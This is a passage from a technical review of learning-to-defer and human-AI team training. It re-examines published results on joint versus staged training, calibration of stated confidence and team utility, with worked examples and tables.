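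A less intended kind of underfitting appears when asking the human has a fixed cost. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, traced it to the way the loss of Mozannar and Sontag handles that cost. With a cost c above zero, the loss gives some credit to every label, including the wrong ones. On a case that the human always gets wrong, the ideal output for each of K labels is

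(P(label | x) + c) / (1 + K·c)

Suppose there are 100 labels and the correct one is certain. When the cost c is 0, the ideal output gives the correct label 100%. When c is 0.04, as in the earlier hospital example, the correct label gets 21% and each wrong label gets 0.8%. When c is 0.5, those shares are 2.9% and 1.0%. The loss remains consistent because the correct label still comes first, but a model trained on limited data can easily confuse labels separated by such small margins.

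Narasimhan and colleagues showed this underfitting on photographs in 100 classes, with a small network as the classifier and a larger one as the expert. As they raised the cost from 0 towards 1, the classifier's accuracy fell substantially, even on its own training images. With the original version of the loss, the classifier underfits only the cases the expert gets wrong, but those are the cases where the team most needs it.

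The proposed remedy partly returns to staged training by keeping the cost, c, out of the classifier's training. One version trains the system with c = 0 and adds the cost later, when comparing confidences, so engineers can change c without retraining. The other trains with c = 0, freezes the classifier, and retrains only the score for deferring.

### Classifier collapse with many annotators

Adding human experts can make a model underfit, even when asking them is free. If Mozannar and Sontag's loss adds a reward for each expert who is right, the correct label has to share probability with those experts. In the ideal output that Montreuil and colleagues derived for this case, with 20 annotators who are each right 95% of the time, a label that is certainly correct gets only 5% of the probability and each annotator gets 4.75%. Duplicating an annotator shrinks the correct label's share further,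 even though the copy adds no information.

They compared several losses on CIFAR-10H, which adds answers from online workers to the CIFAR-10 test photographs. They trained a network on ordinary photographs, froze it, and then trained only a final layer with each loss. For each image they drew up to 20 human answers, and the system could use its own answer or pick one of the human ones. The table shows averages with 20 annotators.

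| Training loss | Coverage | System accuracy | Standalone accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy loss, no deferral | 100% | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| Mozannar and Sontag's, extended to many experts | 18.3% | 95.1% | 74.2% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 0.2% | 94.9% | 47.0% |
| Linear loss from Mao's group (2025) | 0.0% | 94.8% | 4.5% |
| Montreuil and colleagues' | 53.0% | 96.1% | 88.9% |

The asymmetric softmax and the linear loss both deferred more than 99% of cases, so their system accuracy of about 95%, six points above the AI alone, is simply the accuracy of the human answers. The classifier trained with the linear loss did worse than random guessing among ten classes, and this had almost no effect on system accuracy. Montreuil and colleagues attribute the asymmetric softmax's failure to errors in predicting the experts, which affect the classifier's training more as the number of experts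 grows. They attribute the linear loss's failure to the little correction it gives when the network puts almost no probability on any acceptable answer.

These results came from one training run for each of five random draws of the human answers. The standalone accuracy of the asymmetric softmax varied between draws with a standard deviation of 43.5 points. Montreuil and colleagues then repeated the experiment with three training runs per draw, or 45 runs per loss across groups of 5, 10 and 20 annotators. This time Mozannar and Sontag's loss did not damage the classifier, whose accuracy stayed between 88.5% and 89.3%. But the asymmetric softmax produced at least one classifier with an accuracy below 1%, and the linear loss never produced one above 33%. The collapse is therefore a risk with some losses, though the ranges don't show how often it happens.

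The classifier's standalone accuracy stayed between 88.6% and 89.4% in all 45 runs with Montreuil and colleagues' own loss, which separates the classifier's part from the estimates of expert accuracy. Narasimhan and colleagues had used a similar loss for a single expert. With separate networks, team accuracy on a set of clothing images with programmed experts differed by less than 0.1 points between one-stage and two-stage training. A shared network raised team accuracy by 0.3 to 0.5 points over separate ones, and its classifier was also more accurate alone. In that experiment, learning about the experts seems to have improved the classifier's features, so joint training helped without making the classifier specialise.

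## What did the first joint-training experiments find?

The earliest joint-training experiments used very small networks, where gains should in theory be largest. In 2017, Madras and colleagues trained a classifier and router together to predict whether defendants would reoffend and how ill patients were. The networks had 5 and 20 hidden units, the values computed between a network's input and output. The simulated decision-makers saw extra information and erred on 24% and 16% of cases, compared with 29% and 21% for ordinary classifiers. With these decision-makers, joint training did about as well as fitting deferral thresholds to a finished classifier. With a less reliable decision-maker, learning to defer beat rejection learning at every rate of deferral. This shows that it helps to know where the decision-maker is weak, but not that it helps to change the classifier.

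In 2020, Wilder and colleagues tested joint training using answers from real people. They compared each jointly trained system with a counterpart trained in stages. Both had the same kind of network, the same human answers and the same penalty for asking a person, so any difference comes from how they were trained.

### Galaxies and lymph nodes

The first task came from Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers sort images of galaxies by shape. Wilder and colleagues used 10,000 images for training and 4,000 for testing, with five possible classes. The human answer was one volunteer's label, and the correct answer was the consensus of more than 30 volunteers.

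The classifier's only input was measurements that software had extracted from the images. Kamar, Hacker and Horvitz (2012), in *Combining Human and Machine Intelligence in Large-scale Crowdsourcing*, had worked with the same project and had 453 such measurements per galaxy. They gave a galaxy a definite class only if at least 80% of its volunteers agreed, and those classes matched expert opinion in more than 90% of cases. Up to a tenth of the "correct" answers could therefore be wrong by an expert's standard, which is a lot when the best systems' measured losses were only a few percent.

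The second task, CAMELYON16, was to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. Wilder and colleagues took the human answers from a panel of pathologists who read 127 slides under time pressure, and checked them against an expert's untimed diagnoses. The panel missed about 37% of the slides with cancer, mostly those with very small deposits, but rarely reported cancer where there was none.

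A large image network first marked the suspicious patches on each slide. The classifier then used a few summary measurements, such as the size of the largest suspicious region. Pretraining also used another 270 slides without panel readings.

### Two ways to decide when to ask

Wilder and colleagues built two kinds of system. The "discriminative" kind learns directly from the features which answer to give and whether to ask the human. In its joint version, the classifier and router together minimise

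ℓ(y, q·h + (1 − q)·m) + c·q

Here m is the classifier's probabilities, h is the human's answer (treated as 100% on one label), and c is the cost of asking the human. During training, the router's output q can take any value between 0 and 1. The function ℓ measures how far the blended answer is from the true answer, y.

The blend determines where the classifier has to improve. Suppose ℓ is the usual logarithmic loss. If the human is right and q is 0.9, raising the classifier's probability for the true answer from 10% to 90% lowers the loss by only 0.08. If the human is right and q is 0.1, the same improvement lowers it by 1.57. If the human is wrong, the reduction is 2.20 whatever q is. Training therefore pushes the classifier hardest on cases that it must answer itself and on cases that the human gets wrong.

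Once trained, the system asks the human when q is greater than (1 − q) times the classifier's highest probability, and the human's answer is final. At q = 0.4, for example, it asks whenever the classifier is less than 67% confident.

The second kind of system calculates the value of information, which is how much the human's answer would improve the decision on average. It uses three networks. The first predicts the correct answer from the features, the second predicts the human's answer, and the third predicts the correct answer from both the features and the human's answer.

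Suppose the first network puts the chance that a scan shows disease at 70%. The second puts the chance that the radiologist will say "disease" at 75%. The third estimates that the chance of disease would rise to 90% if the radiologist said "disease" and fall to 10% if the radiologist said "no disease". By these estimates, the system would be right 70% of the time without asking and 90% after asking, so it should ask if a reading costs less than a fifth as much as an error. Unlike in plain deferral, the system makes the final decision and can overrule the radiologist.

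In the staged version, Wilder and colleagues trained each network separately to make its own prediction as accurately as possible, then calibrated the probabilities. In the joint version, they trained all three networks together on the team's loss and recalibrated the probabilities at intervals. The staged version is a strong baseline because it models the human's behavior and accounts for the penalty for consulting the human.

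### The reductions in loss

Wilder and colleagues scored each system by its total loss, which is its error rate plus a penalty for the questions it asks. They varied the penalty for a question from 0 to 0.2 times the penalty for an error. The table shows how much joint training reduced the total loss of the value-of-information systems compared with staged training. A negative number means that joint training did worse for at least one question penalty. A one-layer network has no hidden units.

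| Task | Network | Smallest reduction | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy Zoo | One layer | 21.8% | 38.9% | 73.3% |
| Galaxy Zoo | Two layers, 50 hidden units | 2.13% | 9.02% | 14.0% |
| Galaxy Zoo | Two layers, 100 hidden units | −1.05% | 8.89% | 13.5% |
| CAMELYON16 | One layer | −3.10% | 4.51% | 10.4% |
| CAMELYON16 | Two layers, 20 hidden units | 0.30% | 1.82% | 2.65% |
| CAMELYON16 | Two layers, 50 hidden units | 0.00% | 0.03% | 2.31% |
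| CAMELYON16, missed cancers count double | One layer | −1.26% | 5.13% | 15.2% |
| CAMELYON16, missed cancers count double | Two layers, 20 hidden units | −0.80% | 1.91% | 4.85% |
| CAMELYON16, missed cancers count double | Two layers, 50 hidden units | −0.67% | 1.70% | 2.28% |

In their text, Wilder and colleagues describe the reductions as 21–73% for one layer on Galaxy Zoo, 10–15% for two layers, and around 2% for the deeper networks on CAMELYON16. The last two figures are closer to the largest reductions than to the averages. They also write that joint training always beat or tied staged training, but in five of the nine rows it did slightly worse at one or more costs.

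Joint training mostly helped more when the network was smaller, as theory predicts for a classifier that can't get everything right. The discriminative systems on CAMELYON16 fit this pattern well. Joint training lowered their loss by up to 20% with one layer and up to 15% with two layers and 20 hidden units, but made no difference with 50 hidden units. The Galaxy Zoo results fit less well, since the discriminative systems gained 10–15% with one layer and 29% with two. For the value-of-information systems, doubling the hidden units from 50 to 100 barely changed their average gain.

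Wilder and colleagues also counted each missed cancer as two errors, expecting joint training to help more when some errors matter more than others. Among the value-of-information systems with 50 hidden units, where the two approaches had been nearly tied, joint training now had an average advantage of 1.70%. With 20 hidden units, the average advantage hardly changed. Among the discriminative systems with two layers, joint training went from a tie to an advantage of up to 10%.

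On Galaxy Zoo, every difference between joint and staged training was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The differences between discriminative systems on CAMELYON16 were also significant, although several of the value-of-information differences on the 127 slides were not. Wilder and colleagues describe the larger of these as approaching significance, but the examples they give have p-values just under 0.15, well above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

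The way Wilder and colleagues selected their results may have favored joint training. They trained several versions of each joint system, with different weights on errors and questions, and plotted the version with the lowest total loss at each cost. If they selected these versions using the same cases they reported, some of the advantage is luck. Luck could account for a reduction of 2%, but it would explain little of a 39% reduction.

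### How the errors moved

The clearest evidence that joint training changed the classifier comes from the slides. Wilder and colleagues fitted a decision tree to the pathologists' errors and found that over 68% of those errors fell in a region with 10% of the cases. The panel was wrong on about 15% of slides overall, so at that rate the pathologists would have misread nearly every slide in the region, making their answers there almost useless.

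In that region, the staged value-of-information model had an error rate of 0.29 and the joint model made no errors. The joint model made more errors than the staged model in another region, where the pathologists were almost perfect. A team-utility objective is supposed to produce this tradeoff, which lowered the total loss by 2%. But the first region contains only a tenth of the 127 slides, or about 13, so the fall from 0.29 to zero amounts to about four slides.

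The classifier's errors also changed on Galaxy Zoo. The joint system asked volunteers less often about the most common class, which made up over 70% of the galaxies and was easy for the machine, and more often about the harder classes. On one harder class, the joint model made more errors than the staged model when each worked alone, but fewer when each could ask a volunteer. Wilder and colleagues argue that the small increase in questions can't fully explain this improvement. The joint system seems to have become better at finding the galaxies in that class for which a volunteer's answer was useful.

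### Relative and absolute gains

A large percentage reduction in a small loss can be a small gain. A drop in loss from 0.15 to 0.04 is a 73% reduction, and so is a drop from 0.015 to 0.004. Over 1,000 cases, the first is equivalent to 110 fewer errors and the second to 11 fewer.

For the two-layer value-of-information systems on Galaxy Zoo, Wilder and colleagues plotted total losses of roughly 0.03 to 0.04, so an average reduction of 9% amounts to about 0.003, or three errors per 1,000 galaxies. On CAMELYON16, with equal costs and 50 hidden units, the losses were roughly 0.13 to 0.16, so the smaller reduction of 2% also prevents about three errors per 1,000 slides. Only 127 slides were available, and on those the gain is less than half an error.

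The same conversion isn't possible for the highest figure, 73%. Wilder and colleagues left the one-layer value-of-information systems out of their plots because their losses were so different from those of the two-layer systems that including them would have squeezed the other curves together. The one-layer losses were probably much higher, in which case the absolute gain may have been large. But adding a second layer might then have reduced the loss more than joint training did.

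Total loss can also fall without any drop in errors. Suppose each question adds a tenth as much to the loss as an error, and a staged team makes errors on 3% of cases and asks questions on 20%. Its total loss is 0.05. A joint team that makes just as many errors but asks questions on only 10% of cases has a loss of 0.04, which is 20% lower. The saved effort may still be valuable.

VentureBeat's *Microsoft chief scientist humans and AI work better together than alone* repeated the "21-73% reduction in loss" for Galaxy Zoo but called the loss reduction of up to 20% on CAMELYON16 a "performance improvement". If asking the human adds nothing to the loss and the loss starts at 0.20, a 20% reduction raises accuracy by only four percentage points, from 80% to 84%.

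CONSORT (2025), a checklist for reporting randomised trials in medicine, addresses this problem by calling for both the absolute and the relative effect whenever an outcome has two possible values, such as right or wrong.

### Recorded answers and small networks

Both tasks used recorded labels, so the results don't show how people would respond to the system. The plots of total loss show how much joint training adds to staged training, but they have no line for the classifier by itself, so they don't show how much the team gained over the AI alone.

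The jointly trained networks were tiny by present standards. With 453 measurements, 50 hidden units and five classes, a two-layer classifier has about 23,000 weights. On the slides, joint training adjusted only the small networks that used the summary measurements, not the large network that analyzed the tissue images. The experiments therefore can't show whether joint training would have led a large image model to detect different features.

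Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, came closer to testing that. They trained a deep network on the pixels of 10,000 Galaxy Zoo images, using a simpler task with two classes. In each round, their method selects, up to a set limit, the cases where the human's loss is lower than the model's by the widest margin, then trains the model only on the rest. After the last round, a separate network learns to recognise which new cases to hand over to the human.

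Of the five methods the researchers compared, theirs had the lowest test error on the galaxies when up to 60% of cases could go to humans. A deep network can therefore benefit from being trained for team performance. They could not compare their method with the one from 2020 because Wilder and colleagues had not published enough detail to implement it. The researchers also used recorded labels, and suggested running experiments in a real application next.

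## Can a less accurate model raise team utility?

Wilder and colleagues and Okati and colleagues built systems in which software chose when to involve a person. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) instead studied systems that advise a person, and asked whether engineers should give up some standalone accuracy to improve the team's performance. They argue that a model's accuracy matters only when the person relies on it. If people check every uncertain recommendation anyway, the model can do worse on those cases in exchange for being confidently right more often.

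### Accept or solve

Bansal and colleagues modelled a user who either accepts the AI's recommendation for each case or ignores it and solves the case alone. A correct decision adds 1 to the team's utility, a wrong one subtracts β, and solving a case alone subtracts λ for the effort.

| | Final decision correct | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1 | −β |
| Solve | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

The model assumes that the user is equally likely to be right on every case they solve, with probability a. It also assumes that the user believes the AI's stated confidence, p, and always picks the option with the higher expected payoff. Accepting is then worth (1 + β)p − β and solving is worth (1 + β)a − β − λ, so the user accepts whenever p is at least

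c = a − λ / (1 + β)

Here c is a confidence level, and λ is the cost of human effort. In the main experiments a = 1, λ = 0.5 and β = 1, which gives c = 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. Solving a case always earns 0.5. Accepting earns 2p − 1 on average, where p is the chance that the AI is right, so the two options earn the same when p is 75%. Because this user never makes a mistake alone, the AI can save effort but can't make the team more accurate than the human.

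An invented example with 1,000 cases shows how a less accurate model can be the better adviser. Both models state their confidence honestly.

| | More accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with 95% confidence | 500 | 700 |
| Other cases | 500 with 70% confidence | 300 with 50% confidence |
| Standalone accuracy | 82.5% | 81.5% |
| Payoff from accepted cases | 450 | 630 |
| Payoff from solved cases | 250 | 150 |
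| Average payoff per case | 0.70 | 0.78 |

The user can rely on the second model for 200 more cases. The model is only guessing on the uncertain cases, but that doesn't matter because the user solves those either way.

As with joint training in deferral systems, this tradeoff exists only because the model is limited. If a model gave the true probability of each answer, the user could tell exactly which recommendations to accept, and no other model could produce higher team utility.

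### Expected utility and empirical utility

There are two ways to score such a team when the true answers are known. Empirical utility uses the actual payoffs, so with β = 1 an accepted recommendation earns 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. Expected utility, which Bansal and colleagues used as their training objective, instead gives each accepted recommendation a score of

(1 + β) · h_y − β

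where h_y is the probability that the model gave to the true answer. For a yes-or-no question answered with 80% confidence, the score is 0.6 if the answer is right and −0.6 if it is wrong. Cases that the user solves get the same constant score whatever the model's answer.

A model can therefore raise its expected utility without changing any decision. Suppose it is right on 90 of 100 cases and assigns 80% confidence to each. Its expected utility is (90 × 0.6 − 10 × 0.6) / 100 = 0.48. If it assigns 99% confidence instead, each correct recommendation scores 0.98 and each wrong one −0.98, so expected utility rises to 0.784. Both confidence levels are above the 75% threshold, so in either case the user accepts all 100 recommendations, makes the same 10 mistakes, and gets an empirical utility of 0.80.

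The honest confidence here is 90%, which would score only 0.64. The score rewards exaggeration because it rises linearly with the stated probability, although Bansal and colleagues write that expected utility encourages calibrated confidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes the same flaw in a payment scheme for weather forecasters, where a forecaster is paid the probability she gave to the actual weather. If she believes that sun has a 70% chance, cloud 20% and rain 10%, she can expect 0.54 by reporting those beliefs and 0.70 by claiming that sun is certain.

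Expected utility also undervalues calibrated models. If a model is 80% confident and right 80% of the time, accepting its advice earns an average of 0.60 per case, more than the 0.50 from solving, but its expected utility is only 0.36. With these payoffs, any calibrated model whose confidence is between 75% and about 85% scores below the human even though it is at least as good. Training can therefore raise expected utility without helping anyone, either by inflating the model's confidence or by lowering it below 75% so that the user takes over.

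A model that could set its confidence separately for every case would avoid the problem. It would report full confidence wherever its answer had at least a 75% chance of being right and leave the other cases to the user. This policy also maximizes empirical utility. A logistic regression is much more constrained, because its confidence varies smoothly with the features.

### Results on six datasets

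Bansal and colleagues tested their objective on four real datasets and two synthetic ones. The real datasets were used to predict credit risk (FICO and German), whether defendants would reoffend (Recidivism), and whether hospital patients would die (MIMIC). The synthetic ones were Moons, a standard test with two crescent-shaped groups, and Scenario1, which the researchers designed to illustrate their argument. They trained a linear model and a small neural network with two hidden layers, first for accuracy and then for expected utility.

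The second stage had to start from the model already trained for accuracy. A randomly initialised model was uncertain about most cases, and the user would solve those without its help. Small changes to the model therefore didn't affect the score, so training had no gradient to follow.

The table shows averages over 50 random splits of the data, with the accuracy-trained model before each arrow and the team-trained model after it.

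| Dataset and model | Standalone accuracy | Expected utility | Empirical utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO, linear | 72.9% → 48.2% | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |
| FICO, network | 72.5% → 48.1% | 0.472 → 0.500 | 0.574 → 0.500 |
| German, linear | 75.4% → 73.9% | 0.529 → 0.529 | 0.594 → 0.575 |
| German, network | 75.2% → 71.6% | 0.530 → 0.503 | 0.618 → 0.562 |
| MIMIC, linear | 88.1% → 87.7% | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |
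| MIMIC, network | 88.1% → 88.0% | 0.719 → 0.768 | 0.799 → 0.770 |
| Recidivism, linear | 66.9% → 49.9% | 0.485 → 0.500 | 0.520 → 0.500 |
| Recidivism, network | 67.4% → 50.6% | 0.467 → 0.500 | 0.521 → 0.500 |
| Moons, linear | 88.5% → 86.5% | 0.687 → 0.766 | 0.790 → 0.784 |
| Moons, network | 100% → 100% | 0.944 → 0.993 | 0.989 → 0.995 |
| Scenario1, linear | 85.8% → 69.3% | 0.524 → 0.626 | 0.593 → 0.654 |
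| Scenario1, network | 100% → 90.0% | 0.826 → 0.906 | 0.854 → 0.911 |

Expected utility rose in 10 of the 12 rows. But empirical utility fell in all eight rows with real data and rose only in three of the four synthetic rows. So no experiment on real data showed a less accurate model improving the team's actual payoff.

On FICO and Recidivism, every team-trained model ended at exactly 0.500 on both measures, the same as the human alone. Training had made the models uncertain about every case, so the user solved all of them. The models' accuracy fell to about chance, but this did not lower the team's score because the user never relied on their answers.

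Bansal and colleagues take these two datasets as a warning that an AI model can be worse than no AI, since the accuracy-trained models had expected utilities below 0.5. But the same models had empirical utilities above 0.5. By that measure, the accurate linear model on FICO gained 0.075 per case over the human alone, and training for the team lost that gain.

On MIMIC the models seem to have become overconfident instead. After team training, the linear model's expected utility rose from 0.694 to 0.760, while its empirical utility fell from 0.800 to 0.765. The two measures converge when a model's confidence is nearly 100% on the cases the user accepts. Accepting every recommendation from a model with 87.7% accuracy would give a utility of 0.754, so the user was probably checking very few cases.

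The Scenario1 network is the clearest example of a less accurate model helping the team, but raising the original network's confidence may have been an easier way to help. The original network was always right, yet its empirical utility was only 0.854, which means the user was still solving about 29% of the cases. If its confidence had been higher, the user could have accepted every recommendation, for a utility of about 1.0, compared with the 0.911 that team training achieved. Recalibrating the accurate model's confidence would have been an important baseline, but the published comparisons don't include it.

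### An exhaustive search for better models

Gradient-based training can get stuck, so empirical utility might have fallen because training failed to find the best model. To check, Bansal and colleagues cut each real dataset down to its two most informative features so they could search linear models exhaustively. They compared the model that had the lowest ordinary training loss to the models that maximised expected and empirical utility. The table shows changes on test data, averaged over five runs.

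| Dataset | Expected utility, when maximising expected utility | Empirical utility, when maximising expected utility | Empirical utility, when maximising empirical utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | +0.025 | −0.011 | −0.004 |
| German | +0.076 | −0.004 | −0.016 |
| MIMIC | +0.121 | −0.009 | +0.005 |
| Recidivism | +0.022 | −0.017 | +0.007 |
| Moons | +0.016 | −0.006 | +0.034 |
| Scenario1 | +0.045 | +0.069 | +0.068 |

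Even with an exhaustive search, raising expected utility lowered empirical utility on five of the six datasets. The mismatch therefore comes at least partly from the objective.

The last column shows the results of a search for the right goal. The search found better models for four datasets, but the gains on real data were at most 0.007 per case. Over 1,000 cases, that is worth about as much as sparing the user 14 cases. Bansal and colleagues attribute the losses on FICO and German to overfitting, since the models that scored best on the training data did worse on new cases.

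Exhaustive search also helped ordinary training. On Scenario1, searching exhaustively for the lowest ordinary loss produced a linear model with an empirical utility of 0.715. In the main experiment, which trained models using gradients, the team-trained linear model reached only 0.654.

Exhaustive search is impractical with hundreds of features, and gradient-based training can't maximise empirical utility directly, just as it can't minimise the team loss in deferral. Bansal and colleagues also tried a compromise, a loss that equals the ordinary training loss where the user accepts the AI's recommendation and is constant where the user solves the task themselves. It improved empirical utility marginally at best.

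### Less accurate users and costlier errors

The gain in expected utility was larger on all six datasets when the human was 80% accurate than when the human was 100% accurate. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the lower accuracy reduces the acceptance threshold from 75% to 55%, so the user relies on the AI more often. The linear model's gain rose from 0.013 to 0.133 on FICO and from 0.066 to 0.127 on MIMIC. On FICO and Recidivism the model also stopped withdrawing, since a human who is right 80% of the time has an expected utility of only 0.1 per case when working alone.

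Increasing the penalty for errors had a less consistent effect. Raising β from 1 to 5 moves the threshold for accepting a recommendation from 75% to about 92%, so the user accepts fewer of them. Bansal and colleagues report that gains shrank on most datasets. Gains did shrink on MIMIC, Recidivism and Scenario1, where they fell to almost nothing. But they rose slightly on FICO and Moons, and from 0 to 0.118 on German. Even then, the team's expected utility on German was 0.485, below the 0.5 that the human would get alone.

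These comparisons report only expected utility, so some of the gains may come from exaggerated confidence or from withdrawal. They don't show how much the user's actual payoff changed.

### Is expected utility the right goal?

Bansal and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and defend expected utility as the standard of rational choice under uncertainty, citing John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory that an ideal decision maximises it. That theory is a good guide for a user who has to choose between accepting and solving before the answer is known, but it is a weaker reason for scoring a finished model by its own confidence. When the answers are known, averaging the actual payoffs over many test cases already estimates what the team can expect to earn.

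They also argue that expected utility is useful when outcomes arrive late or when the correct answer is a matter of degree. The second point is reasonable, but late outcomes are a problem for their formula too, because it uses the probability the model gave to the true answer.

The other open question was whether real people behave like the user in the model. Bansal and colleagues called human-subject studies an important next step and asked whether such a simple user model was enough to produce gains in practice. They also warned that their assumed policy, in which the user stops thinking whenever the AI is confident, could be dangerous in real use.

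### More realistic models of the user

Mahmood, Lu and Yin (2024) responded to that call in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*. They object that real users are neither fully rational nor equally accurate on every case. In their model, people keep their own answer when they feel confident enough in it and otherwise take the AI's, regardless of the AI's stated confidence.

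This leads to a simpler training method. If a person's confidence on a case is C, and the confidence level at which they stop taking the AI's advice is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, they will take the advice with probability 1 − C. Mahmood and colleagues weight each case by that probability in ordinary accuracy training. A case on which people are 90% confident counts for 0.1, and one on which they are 40% confident counts for 0.6. Every case with some chance of being handed to the AI keeps some weight, so training avoids the flat regions that hindered the earlier method.

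In an experiment with 130 people, teams using the weighted model were right 75% of the time, compared with 68% for teams using a standard model, even though the weighted model was less accurate alone (67% compared with 73%). However, the researchers had stopped training both models early to keep them from becoming much better than the humans. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) reports a similar pattern in a hiring game with hand-designed recommendation rules.

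A model that is weak where people are strong may also lose their trust. In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) assume that the probability of people taking an AI's advice when they are unsure equals how often it agrees with them when they are confident. Suppose people are right on 50% of the cases they are unsure about. A standard AI is right on 70% of those cases and agrees with people on 90% of the confident ones, so the team gets 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 50% = 68% of the unsure cases right. A specialised AI is right on 80% of the unsure cases but agrees with people on only half of the confident ones, so the team's accuracy on the unsure cases drops to 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%. Amin and colleagues propose training two models, one to agree with people where they are confident and one to help where they are not, and switching between them.

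Disagreement also takes up time. In *The Value of AI Advice*, Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) subtract from the team's utility whenever a person has to weigh advice that contradicts their own judgment, and let the AI withhold advice whose benefit is smaller than this penalty. Their objective also includes the chance that the person will reject good advice or accept bad advice, so fitting it requires data on how that person responds to advice.

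*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows in a theoretical model that a more capable AI can make a team less accurate when the worker double-counts the evidence they share with the AI. In the same model, a fully rational worker with an AI would always do at least as well as either alone.

Exaggerated confidence may sometimes help people who give good advice too little weight, even though it looks like a defect in the training objective. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, fitted a model of how people respond to advice and used it to choose what confidence to display. The displayed confidence was overstated, and people who saw it made more accurate final decisions. The advice in these tests was more accurate than the people receiving it, and Vodrahalli and colleagues caution that the method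 can mislead users and isn't suitable for practical use. The user in Bansal and colleagues' model could not benefit if an honest AI began to exaggerate, because that user already gives stated confidence exactly the weight it deserves.

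## How large are the gains with simulated experts?

Bansal and colleagues modeled the user as a formula, and many experiments on deferral systems also replace the human with a short program, following Mozannar and Sontag (2020). In Mozannar and Sontag's image tasks, the simulated expert is perfect or nearly perfect on the first k classes and picks a class at random for images from the remaining classes. In their tests on tweets and X-rays, it has one fixed accuracy on one kind of case and a different one on the rest.

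The table shows how much better joint training did than the confidence comparison.

| Task | Where the simulated expert is strong | Advantage of joint training |
|---|---|---|
| 200 randomly generated datasets | One of two groups | 6.39 points (95% interval 3.71 to 9.06) |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 training images | k of 10 classes | 1.01 points on average |
| CIFAR-10, 2,000 training images | 5 of 10 classes | 7.8 points |
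| CIFAR-100 | k of 100 classes | 1.60 points on average for k from 30 to 90 |
| Hate speech | Tweets in one dialect, or neither | −0.18 to 0.49 points |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | X-rays that show medical devices | 0.001 to 0.032 in AUROC |

On real photographs and tweets with plenty of training data, joint training improved team performance by between roughly zero and 2.4 points. The two largest gains came from a model too simple for its task and a model trained on very few images.

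The simple model was the linear one used on the generated datasets. For these datasets, Mozannar and Sontag also built an oracle that was given each case's group and trained its classifier only on the group the expert didn't cover. Joint training did as well as this oracle, with a difference of 0.22 points (interval −1.71 to 2.15). It therefore achieved nearly all of the available gain, though the datasets were designed to make a gain possible.

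### Experts who know some classes

On CIFAR-10, the classifier alone was right on only 90.47% of images, partly because Mozannar and Sontag had deliberately weakened it. The table shows how team accuracy changed with the number of classes the expert knew. The expert's accuracy can be calculated from the rule, since a random guess among ten classes is right 10% of the time.

| Classes the expert knows | Expert alone | Confidence comparison | Joint training | Difference |
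|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 90.56% | 91.01% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 46% | 91.41% | 92.69% | 1.28 |
| 6 | 64% | 94.15% | 96.03% | 1.88 |
| 8 | 82% | 97.35% | 98.25% | 0.90 |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.00 |

Averaged over all ten values of k, the confidence comparison added 3.6 points to the AI's accuracy and joint training added another 1.0. About four fifths of the team's gain therefore required no change to the classifier. Joint training helped most at middle values of k, because an expert who knows only two classes can rarely help and one who knows all ten can answer everything.

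These results use α = 0.5, where α is the weight that controls how far the classifier specialises. At α = 1, the average advantage falls to 0.45 points, and joint training does slightly worse than the confidence comparison at k = 1, 8 and 9. A lower α pushes the system towards deferring wherever the expert is right. Mozannar and Sontag point out that this helps here because their expert is perfect on some classes and guesses on the others. The larger advantage at α = 0.5 therefore depends partly on the rule they wrote for the expert.

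Joint training did not always help. Mozannar and Sontag also trained a system with their own version of the loss from Madras and colleagues, and it almost never deferred to the expert unless the expert knew at least eight classes. The classifier's training loss kept falling towards zero while the expert's loss stayed constant, so the router learned to leave everything to the classifier.

With only 2,000 training images and an expert who knew five classes, joint training reached 70.12% accuracy and the confidence comparison reached 62.33%. But the jointly trained system also sent 64% of images to the expert, compared with 27% for the confidence comparison. At those settings, the confidence comparison does better overall if consulting the expert is counted as more than about a fifth as bad as an error. With all 50,000 images, both systems deferred to the expert a little over a quarter of the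 time, and joint training was 0.9 points more accurate.

The results on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes, also depend on how often the system defers to the expert. The expert there was right 94% of the time on the classes it knew. When it knew between 30 and 90 classes, joint training was more accurate than the confidence comparison at every setting, but it deferred on an average of 33% of images, compared with 18%. Its advantage disappears if each deferral is counted as more than about 11% as bad as an error. When the expert knew only 10 classes, both teams were slightly less accurate than the classifier alone (79.28%).

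### Tweets and X-rays

For the hate-speech task, a language model judged whether each tweet was in African-American English, and this label was used to set the simulated experts' accuracy. The first expert was 90% accurate on all tweets. The second was 75% accurate on African-American English and 90% on the rest, and the third was 90% accurate on African-American English and 75% on the rest. Joint training beat the confidence comparison by 0.14 points with the first expert and 0.49 points with the second, but lost by 0.18 points with the third. Even a router given the expert's error rates did at most 0.8 points better than either method.

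The methods had similar accuracy but differed more in how their errors were divided between dialects. The classifier alone wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English more often than other harmless tweets, by about 23 percentage points. The gap was only 3 points for the expert who was equally accurate on both dialects. Combining this expert with the classifier widened the gap to 45 points under the confidence comparison and 29 under joint training. With the third expert, joint training had the larger gap, at 23 points compared with 15 for the confidence comparison.

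Mozannar and Sontag used CheXpert, a collection of more than 224,000 chest X-rays, to detect five conditions. Their simulated radiologist was more accurate when the X-ray showed support devices, because they reasoned that the radiologist might know such a patient's medical history. They scored the teams by AUROC, which measures how well a team distinguishes X-rays with a condition from those without it.

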